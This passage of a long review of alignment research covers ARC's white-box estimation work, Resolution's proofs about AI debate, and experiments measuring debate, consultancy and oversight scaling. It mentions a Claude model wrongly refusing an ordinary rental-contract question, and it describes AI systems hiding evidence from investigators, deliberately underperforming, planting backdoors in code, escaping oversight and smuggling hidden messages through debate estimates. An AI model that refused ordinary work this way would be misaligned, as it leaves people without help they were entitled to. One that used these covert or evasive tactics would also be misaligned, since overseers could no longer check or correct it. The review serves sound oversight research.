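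The result on rare events is closer to the work's purpose. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that many samples, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Their method was typically off by less than 30% for events 100 times rarer, about one in 570,000. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes several problems outside neural networks where ARC has also matched sampling.

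In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited others to do better in the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants submit a program that estimates the average output of random networks, and the entry with the lowest error within a fixed computing budget wins. Entrants may use sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid it.

In the first phase, by contrast, the networks had 32 layers and the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant's collection of the published entries, includes a test of ARC's own method. The method's advantage shrank from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. A more detailed version ran out of memory.

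For the second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. The change may attract useful improvements, but a win on these networks would be weaker evidence for a principle that is supposed to hold for every type of network. The first phase's results don't refute the principle, since there may be a better estimator for deep networks that nobody has found yet. A high score can also come from cleverer sampling, which is little help with a model that recognises tests.

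### Networks that have learned something

A network with random weights can't do anything useful, and ARC ultimately wants to explain trained ones. It plans to follow a network through training and record each piece of structure as it appears. Winer thinks this is necessary because the structure could be hidden in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Winer also says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

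Christiano (2026) announced his return as executive director in *Returning to ARC*. In the comments, he writes that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He says success on AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models ARC published for this purpose, would be "a huge milestone". One of those models has 432 parameters, while the largest AI systems have trillions.

If the plan worked, overseers would get probabilities but no readable explanation. Christiano discusses a chess program that deliberately plays badly in certain games. The estimator would never output that the program wasn't trying, but it would give the program a lower chance of winning those games. Similarly, an overseer could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something badly wrong.

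The original problem returns here, because if an AI system hid the evidence well enough that the investigation missed it, the estimate would stay low, just as the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks good answers to such questions would give ARC most of what it wants but would still be "far from bulletproof".

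### Is the worst case the right standard?

In ARC's 2021 game, a training method is rejected if it fails in any coherent world, even if it would work on every network anyone ever builds. Christiano and colleagues recognise that optimists about alignment tend to expect either that training on easy questions may simply produce honest answers to hard ones, or that people may be able to supervise somewhat weaker systems, with methods such as debate, and have those systems help solve the rest.

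Some evidence supports the first. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, the large models copied only some of their teacher's mistakes, whereas a perfect simulator of the teacher would have copied them all. But the method worked much less well on ChatGPT's preference data.

Christiano and colleagues reply that a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail soon after the systems gain that ability, with little warning and little time to find another method. They also expect the worst case to be easier to study in some ways, because researchers can work with very simple examples. Developers would learn even from a failed search where their methods are likely to break and what to measure.

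By 2026 Christiano was presenting ARC's work as a backup plan. He guesses there's a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In the remaining cases the methods could work in principle, but developers may apply them too poorly to prevent a takeover. He calls this risk one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. A commenter objected that none of the methods in use today has a real chance of scaling to broadly superhuman AI.

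Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there's a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

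## Resolution: debate between AI systems, with proofs

Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026, wants to find out when debate works, and to prove it. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that debate works. Debate relies on lies being easier to expose than to defend. If they are, a judge weaker than both debaters can reach the right verdict on a question the judge could not have answered alone.

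### The organisation and its plan

Resolution launched under the name Sequent, with researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, held the same post at AISI and worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before that. Its largest office is in Berkeley, and it plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the founding to June and the first large grant to July.

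That grant comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing power the work needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant ever.

Resolution plans to work on several approaches to alignment at once, each under a director with a lot of freedom, and accepts that all of them could fail. One approach is scalable oversight, and another is learning theory, the mathematics of what a system will learn from given training. Timaeus is involved in the learning theory work. Resolution expects the two approaches to need each other. Learning theory might show when to intervene in training, but it can't determine what behaviour to aim for, and better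 oversight could supply that.

Resolution will spend much of the money on having AI systems do the research. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving argues that AI systems are better suited to theory than to experiments, because they are best at tasks with a clear right answer and a computer can check a proof. He also says that the AI companies do hardly any theory. In its launch post, Resolution cautions that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems don't yet have the judgement of the best researchers. It adds that experiments are still necessary, because a correct proof about a simplified model of AI doesn't show that real systems behave like the model.

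### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Suppose an AI system called Alice has done a 1,024-line calculation, in which each line adds a number to the total from the line before. Alice made one mistake. Line 700 reads 48,213 + 1,960 = 50,273, but the correct sum is 50,173, so the final figure is wrong too. The judge has time to check only one line. A second system, Bob, is as capable as Alice and earns a reward for showing that the final figure is wrong.

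Everyone accepts the starting figure. Bob asks Alice for the total halfway through, after line 512, and compares it with his own calculation. Alice's total is right, so the mistake must be in the second half, and Bob asks for the total at the middle of that half.

| Round | Lines in dispute | Bob asks for the total after line | Alice's total is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 512 | right |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 768 | wrong |
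| 3 | 513–768 | 640 | right |
| 4 | 641–768 | 704 | wrong |
| 5 | 641–704 | 672 | right |
| 6 | 673–704 | 688 | right |
| 7 | 689–704 | 696 | right |
| 8 | 697–704 | 700 | wrong |
| 9 | 697–700 | 698 | right |
| 10 | 699–700 | 699 | right |

Only line 700 is left. The judge adds two numbers, sees that Alice's sum is wrong, and rejects the final figure without looking at the other 1,023 lines.

Alice can't hide a mistake by giving a false total partway through. If she gave a false total after line 512, the first half would start from an agreed figure and end with a false one, so it would contain a mistake, and Bob would search there instead. If her whole calculation were correct, any line Bob ended up at would pass the judge's check, and he would lose.

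### What the 2018 theorem says

Each extra round doubles the length of calculation that a debate can handle. The original theorem makes this precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. In the theorem, the judge is a computer that can only solve problems in P, those whose solving time grows no faster than some fixed power of their size.

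A single AI system can extend what such a judge can do. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give the example of a long list of logical conditions. Finding a set of true and false values that meets all of them can take far too long, but if the AI system finds one, the judge can check it quickly. If no such set exists, the AI system has nothing comparable to show the judge as proof.

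With two debaters, the judge can settle much harder questions. Alice wins if she has an opening argument and an answer to every reply Bob could make, turn after turn, until the judge decides in her favour. If the number of turns is limited to a fixed power of the problem's size, the judge can settle exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. They include finding the winner, under perfect play, of some board games on boards of any size.

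The theorem makes the strong assumptions that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never gets the last check wrong. A hundred rounds of halving would find a mistake in a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ lines, but only if Bob knew the correct total halfway through, and no real computer could work that out.

### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with people showed that debate can fail when the debaters have limited abilities. Irving recalls hiring Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates in which people argued about the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know them. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop each one, until she found one she couldn't stop. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but had a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater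 could only say that something must be wrong, and the dishonest one would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. In the ledger example, Bob could redo Alice's sums. Suppose instead that Alice supports a false claim with 99 smaller claims, all of which have to be true, and that one of them is false. Bob has other evidence that the main claim is false, so he knows that at least one of the 99 is false, but not which. If he picks one at random, he has a 1 in 99 chance of finding the false one. If that claim rests on 99 more, and the false one among those rests on another 99, his chance of tracing the flaw through all three levels is 1 in 970,299.

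The judge can't just believe Bob when he says there must be a flaw, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Training only has to reward her for producing arguments that nobody can refute.

Irving expects other methods, including iterated amplification, the method behind Ought's work, to run into the same problem once they reach questions that people can't judge. "We don't have a good solution to this problem," he says. In a comment on LessWrong, he says that later experiments on scalable oversight have been too underpowered to detect the problem. A debate experiment with good results may therefore just not have included any arguments of this kind.

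### Doubly-efficient debate

One answer is to allow only questions for which Bob can always find the flaw. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, Irving and Georgios Piliouras took this approach in 2024 with doubly-efficient debate. They consider questions that a person could settle by following written instructions, given enough time to make every judgement the instructions call for. An AI system can carry out the whole procedure by predicting what people would say at each step, and the judge has to check only one step.

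People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the protocol works with probabilities. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the version for yes-or-no steps:

1. Alice estimates how likely a person is to say yes at this step, given the earlier answers it depends on.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The two numbers are added and any whole part dropped, so that neither debater controls the result. If the result is no higher than Alice's estimate, the answer at this step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
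3. Bob either lets the step stand or stops the debate and says that Alice's estimate is wrong.
4. If Bob stops the debate, the judge collects many human answers to that one question. Alice loses if the share of yeses is too far from her estimate, and Bob loses if it isn't.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last answer is the verdict.

If the right answer is yes, Alice has a strategy that wins at least two times in three, whatever Bob does. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, so in principle a person could oversee a billion-step procedure with no more effort than a thousand-step one.

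The proof assumes that if the probability of a yes shifts slightly at every step, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times as much, for some fixed number K. Even when K is 1, the proof's formula requires more than 19 million answers to the disputed question. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than they need to be, but this one would have to be far smaller before anyone could use the protocol with human judges. The proof also treats each repeated answer as independent of the last, but a person who has just answered a question will probably give the same answer again.

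The restriction to written procedures is more serious. An engineer reviewing a large overnight code change has no list of instructions that would lead to the right verdict if followed for long enough. AI systems are also useful partly because they can answer questions that nobody has written a method for.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 the same three researchers published a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

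In the earlier example of 99 claims with one unknown flaw, Bob can give each claim a probability of about 99%. If Alice doesn't know which claim is false, she can't tell which of Bob's estimates to challenge. Her ignorance didn't put her at a disadvantage in the older protocol, because Bob had to find the flaw, but in this one she needs to know more than Bob does to win.

The estimates can settle the main claim only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The argument from the 99 claims would be unstable, since the main claim depends on every one of them. According to Irving, the protocol also requires Alice to know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Without that condition, a mathematician could rewrite a problem so that it had plenty of independent evidence in theory, none of which Alice could supply.

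*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the guarantee. First, it holds on average over many questions, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Second, Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy of Alice's, but the reply depends on her strategy, possibly in a complicated way, so training would have to keep finding new replies as her strategy changed.

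### Penalising fragile arguments

Li and colleagues fix both weaknesses for the same class of problems. They are at the University of Texas at Austin, UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind. None belongs to Resolution, but one, Brown-Cohen, was Irving's co-author on the two earlier protocols.

In one example, an AI agent, again called Alice, has carried out a social science research project, and Bob disputes one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. If there are 99 papers and the assumption should be rejected, at most 49 of them are correct and support it, so if Alice claims more than 49, some of her claims must be false. Bob picks one of Alice's supporting papers at random and disputes it.

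| Papers that Alice says support her | False ones among them, at least | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 41 | 46% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 50 | 1 | 2% |

In the last row, Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding the false one. The new protocol lets him instead show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single errors, in which case she loses immediately, even if everything she said was true. Li and colleagues consider this rule natural when each step depends on fuzzy human judgement, because people should distrust a conclusion that one misjudged paper could overturn.

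A number from complexity theory, written ρ, measures this sensitivity. For a majority vote in which Alice claims two-thirds of the papers, ρ is 4, and Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ, or one in four. The calculation that gives ρ also gives how often Bob should pick each smaller claim, whatever rule combines them. If the argument has d levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

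With three levels and ρ = 4, a single run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. About 300 runs would catch it 99% of the time, and each run would need one human verdict. That is still a lot of verdicts, but far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the full tree, where each claim splits into 99 at each of three levels. Bob's way of choosing works whatever strategy Alice uses, and the guarantee covers each individual question.

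Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers needs at least on the order of ρᵈ questions. A protocol can need fewer only if it uses some knowledge of how people reach their judgements, which all theoretical work on debate so far has left out.

The protocol doesn't help with arguments in which every step has to hold. For the ledger, splitting a stretch of lines in two gives ρ = 2, because a mistake in either half makes the total wrong. Ten levels then need on the order of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 questions, as many as there are lines. The original debate was quick there only because Bob could tell which half was wrong. Long mathematical proofs have the same structure, so the new protocol suits questions with plenty of overlapping evidence better than long chains of reasoning.

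### What an honest debater can get away with

Holland and colleagues, who are also outside Resolution, at the Australian research agency CSIRO, ask what a debater can do without ever losing. A debater who argues for the right answer still chooses which true facts to mention, in what order, and how to present them. Those choices could lead the judge to the right verdict but leave a wrong impression of something else.

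Their proof concerns something easier to measure than the problem that motivates it. They suppose that Alice, in the doubly-efficient protocol, wants to reveal a fact unrelated to the debate. Her estimates don't have to be exact, and when K is 1 the judge accepts errors of up to 1/600. So she can raise every estimate slightly if the fact is true and lower them slightly if it's false. Bob can't win by objecting to any single step.

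Suppose people are evenly split at each step and Alice shifts her estimates by 0.001. One step reveals almost nothing, but after a million steps, someone who saw only the yes-or-no answers could count the yeses and guess the fact correctly about 98% of the time. Holland and colleagues prove that the information grows in proportion to the number of rounds until the whole fact is revealed, while small shifts do not affect Alice's chance of winning.

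The proof shows that a debate can carry a hidden message even when the verdict is correct and the statements leading to it are accurate, which is a concern if one AI system reads another's debates. It doesn't show that debaters can mislead human judges with true statements. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the other debater check a run of recent steps for estimates that consistently lean one way. This requires more work from the judge and limits only this trick.

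### Can training find the honest strategy?

All these protocols guarantee that honest debaters can win, but not that training will produce them. Resolution lists this training question among the problems it wants to work on. Its launch post calls debate useless if the safe outcomes exist in theory "but cannot be reached by practical training".

Lechner and colleagues, at the Vector Institute and other Canadian institutions, are among the first to study the learning problem directly. In their model, the debaters do not initially know how the judge decides. For each question in a series, the first debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the correct answer, so they have to learn from the verdicts alone both what is true and what persuades the judge. Lechner and colleagues count the wrong answers the first debater proposes.

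On some problems, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters can learn them after only a fixed number of mistakes. When the two cooperate, the second debater raises objections in good faith to lead the judge to the right conclusion. The advantage of cooperation is awkward for debate as a training method, since the case for debate rests on the two sides being opponents. But these examples were built to show that such problems exist, so we can't infer from them how common the problems are.

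The result about judges who make mistakes may matter more. Suppose cooperating debaters would make d mistakes in total with a perfect judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, there are problems on which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. When a learner is shown the answers directly and k of them are wrong, those errors add only about k mistakes in the long run. If d were 20 and the judge were wrong in 1% of verdicts, debaters could end up wrong on about a fifth of the questions. Human judges are likely to be wrong more often than that. In the sandwiching test by Bowman and colleagues, people with a model's help still got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

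Lechner and colleagues also object to how the theory describes the gap between AI systems and people. In the theorems, AI systems are stronger because they can compute more. But an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, an example ARC also used, is probably ahead of people because it has learned regularities in nature that they haven't. If so, a debater may have learned that a claim is true without having any chain of smaller claims that leads to it.

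### Irving and Yudkowsky

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of superhuman AI, for 90 minutes at a conference called ILIAD III. According to gustaf's transcript, they began by taking turns to state a belief that the other might reject, holding a hand high or low to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky's first belief was that superalignment, which means aligning systems far more capable than people, is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving held his hand high in response. They then discussed how Resolution's work might make a difference, before turning to scalable oversight in detail.

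Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but he isn't confident in the present course. He told 80,000 Hours that the AI companies plan to combine training in good character with scalable oversight and close monitoring. He thinks this could work but calls it "very dicey", and he says the time to slow AI development is now. Resolution is a bet that research can still improve the odds. If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, a sound theorem about debate would help only if it made the problem much easier than he believes it is.

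Irving also disagrees with people who are more optimistic. At OpenAI in 2018 or 2019, he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, argued about whether a model trained on good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew more capable. Amodei thought it would. Irving replied that all the evidence comes from systems at or below human level, and that behaviour could change abruptly above that level, when people can no longer tell what they are rewarding.

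His interviewer, Tom Reed, objected that programs have played Go and chess at a superhuman level for years without any disaster. Irving answered that a Go program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. A human judge is like that opponent, because people don't get better at judging as fast as models improve. The superhuman programs avoided this problem by training against opponents that improved along with them, under rules that always identified the winner.

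Reed also suggested that more capable models would be better at applying what they had learned to new situations. Irving gave two examples of models failing to do this. Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022, had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions, but after some training on poetry it would write racist poems. More recently, one of Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer an ordinary question about his rental contract because it mistook the question for some kind of cyberattack. Irving accepts that models are improving at this but thinks the companies rely on it too much. His examples show that models still make such mistakes, but they don't help predict what much stronger models will do.

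He gives a better argument for working on theory now. Today's models can debate for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply, while people can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Experiments on these models therefore can't show how a long debate between much stronger systems would go, but a mathematical model can at least describe one.

### What would count as progress

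Resolution hopes to prove what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which state that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. Mathematicians have proved such guarantees for some simple learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove its guarantee from assumptions about how training behaves, not for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

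*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists what else debate would need to give an AI system the right training objective. It came from AISI's alignment team, and two of its co-authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, are now at Resolution. One requirement is a solution to obfuscated arguments, which Li and colleagues provide for arguments with enough overlapping evidence. Another is an assurance that training explores enough strategies to find the good ones, which the results on learning suggest will be hard to get. The last is good human input. The theorems mostly assume it, and it's the assumption that real judges are most likely to violate.

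Irving describes a useful result as one that Resolution could take to an AI company. It would identify an obstacle and show, with a proof and a small experiment, that one algorithm fails on it and another succeeds. The company would then have to adapt the better algorithm to its own systems. Good evidence that no algorithm can overcome some obstacle would also be useful, because it would strengthen the case for slowing down.

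The debate theorems don't yet meet this standard. The protocol from Li and colleagues comes with a proof but no experiment on actual models, and researchers have mostly tested simpler forms of debate than those their proofs cover. The theory also has a gap, because the strongest AI systems will probably rely on many rules of thumb that work better than anything people have and that nobody can fully explain. Irving would like a proof, even in a toy setting, that some oversight method works for such a system, but says "currently you absolutely cannot do that".

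## Testing debate and its rivals: honesty scores and capability gaps

Experiments on debate use much simpler rules than the theorems do, usually a few turns between two copies of a language model. Experimenters can easily count how often the judge finds the right answer, but deciding what to compare that count with is harder, and debate's apparent advantage depends heavily on the choice.

### Early results and the consultancy baseline

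Early results were mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about the QuALITY stories, which Bowman and colleagues also used. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the story but showed the judge only the passages the debaters quoted. Debate then outperformed consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got a similar result with language models as debaters, and judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained a model to win such debates against itself in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

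In these experiments the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the human judges' errors under consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Critics object that the comparison is unfair to consultancy. Suppose a judge would get 80% of the questions right alone, but believes any consultant who sounds confident. With confident consultants who are wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy drops to 50%. Debate could beat that and still leave the judge less accurate than working alone.

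*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, added fairer comparisons by having the judge answer alone in some runs and letting the consultant choose which answer to defend in others. Fabien Roger had proposed the latter setup as "open consultancy". On grade-school mathematics, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate did slightly better than consultancy but beat the unaided judge for only one of four judge models. *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* reports a replication with similar results.

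A weakness of open consultancy is that today's models mostly choose to defend the right answer, so a judge who believes everything will look accurate. That accuracy comes from the consultant's honesty, which an oversight protocol is supposed to secure.

### A score for honesty

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case of this problem, a protocol called OpenTrust in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so the judge would be over 90% accurate with no oversight.

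They propose to measure how much better an AI does by telling the truth than by lying. Pallavi Sudhir is at the University of Warwick, and the other two are alumni of MATS, an independent programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. Anthropic funded the project. Their measure, the agent score difference, takes two runs on each question. In one, the AI argues for the true answer, and in the other for the false one:

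agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the AI argue for it. The two don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

Suppose the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6. The difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Honesty has a slight advantage, but the judge still believes the liar more often than not. If a better protocol cut the liar's probability of being believed to 0.2, the difference would rise to about 1.39. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is 0, and an AI in training would have no incentive to tell the truth.

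When identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and the measure is equivalent to the judge's accuracy. In consultancy the measure isn't equivalent to accuracy, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this makes the older comparisons wrong.

They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and three stronger models as debaters and consultants. Some of the stronger models also had a calculator. To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithms with a formula that equals twice the difference between p(true) and p(false), so scores range from −2 to 2.

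| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| The judge reads one argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate scores more than a point higher than consultancy but less than 0.2 higher than the unaided judge, so comparing it only with consultancy would greatly overstate what debate adds. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues infer from the low consultancy scores that asking questions makes a judge easier to manipulate. That may be right, but they also told the consultant, unlike the other roles, that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct, which could partly explain the low scores.

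The number of turns made no clear difference, perhaps because the problems were so easy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the experiment a demonstration and point out that an average can hide the cases that matter most. A protocol that rewards honesty on nearly every question could still let through the one piece of vulnerable code that an AI system needs to escape. The measure also relies on models that lie when told to, and these may be less convincing than models that have learned to deceive.

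### What happens as the gap widens

Those experiments used one judge and a few stronger models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, all at MIT, wanted to know how an overseer's chances change as the supervised system pulls further ahead. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If O is the overseer's rating and S is the supervised system's, then

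chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. If the system is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

Every model played every other, both as overseer and as the system trying to evade oversight, so each has two ratings per game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then plotted how skill in each role rises with general ability.

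| Game | What the overseer has to do | Effect of greater general ability | Overseer's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find one hidden enemy | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side after three rounds | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a working program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
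| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping during five simulated months | Overseers improve, escaping AIs barely do | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, so the judge can barely tell which side is right. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher percentage doesn't show that it works better. All four percentages also come from extending the fitted lines to a 400-point gap. The general ratings of the models in the study ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a gap of only 274.

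The games also differ in what they measure. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their planted faults worked. The overseer was no less likely to spot a working fault from a stronger model than one from a weaker model.

The success rates in the table take into account oversight in several steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step and look for the number of steps that gives the highest overall chance.

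An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose an overseer would beat a system of equal general ability ten times out of eleven, and each extra point of general ability is worth one rating point to either side. Their formula then gives these chances of getting through every step:

| Number of steps | Target 400 points stronger | Target 800 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
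| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 8 | 37% | 27% |

A target 400 points away can be reached in two steps of 200 points, each with a 76% chance of success, so the overall chance is 0.76², or 58%. A target 800 points away takes four such steps, which lowers the overall chance to 0.76⁴, or 33%. Larger steps would each be harder, and smaller ones would add more chances to fail. Even with the best step size, the overall chance of success falls as the gap grows.

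In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do, so the later steps get easier and taking more of them improves the odds of successful oversight. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gain more. Two steps work best over a middle range of capability gaps, but beyond that adding steps only lowers the odds.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the steps as independent, though an early mistake could make later ones more likely. A bigger problem is the assumption that a supervised system can be trusted once the overseer has won. Losing a game of Mafia doesn't make a model honest. The overseer would still have to use its verdicts to train or select a trustworthy model, and none of the games includes that step.

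### Debate as a source of reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines whether verdicts are good enough to train on. Elasky and Nakasako work at Palaestra Research, with support from Coefficient Giving, and Goyal is independent. In the paper's version of debate, a strong model called the proposer writes a solution, and a copy of it, the critic, decides whether to agree. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge labels the solution right or wrong. The consultancy comparison has no critic, and the proposer defends its own solution. Neither setup requires a model to argue against its own assessment, which removes the main objection to the older experiments.

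Elasky and colleagues started with 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. An updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds three sets of mathematics problems. The researchers score the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A perfect judge scores 1, while a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most of the solutions are correct.

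| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
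| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as gains for debate over consultancy. Compared with the solution alone, debate is ahead by more than 0.02 in only four rows, and it is behind for the weakest pair on mathematics. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate beats consultancy only because the consultant's speeches made the judge worse, so even a consultant that believes its own answer can be a poor baseline.

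Where debate helped, it did so mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong solutions. In training, this error is more harmful than rejecting a correct solution because it rewards the model for bad work. On code and logic, the false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three pairs that improved, while the false rejection rate hardly changed.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic wrote. On code, without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in at least 67% of the correct verdicts they reviewed. With a critic, it did so in at most 31%, and mostly summarised what it had read. They tested five pairs of models and present the two conditions as a hypothesis.

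A good score doesn't show that the judge understood the dispute. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judges' behaviour was "rubber stamping". Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the rebuttals changed almost nothing. A long exchange adds little if the judge is mainly copying a better classifier.

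Julian Michael, whose 2023 study introduced consultancy, commented that a critic who is free to agree makes this "a scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate. He thinks scalable oversight needs tests in which the two sides are opponents. He also worried that macro-F1 favours debate, because consultancy pushes the judge towards approving everything. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point and plan to train models on both kinds of debate. In response to the second, they published plain accuracy figures, which show gains of between 2.5 percentage points (Qwen on mathematics) and 10.9 in the five settings where debate helped.

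### Letting the models change their minds

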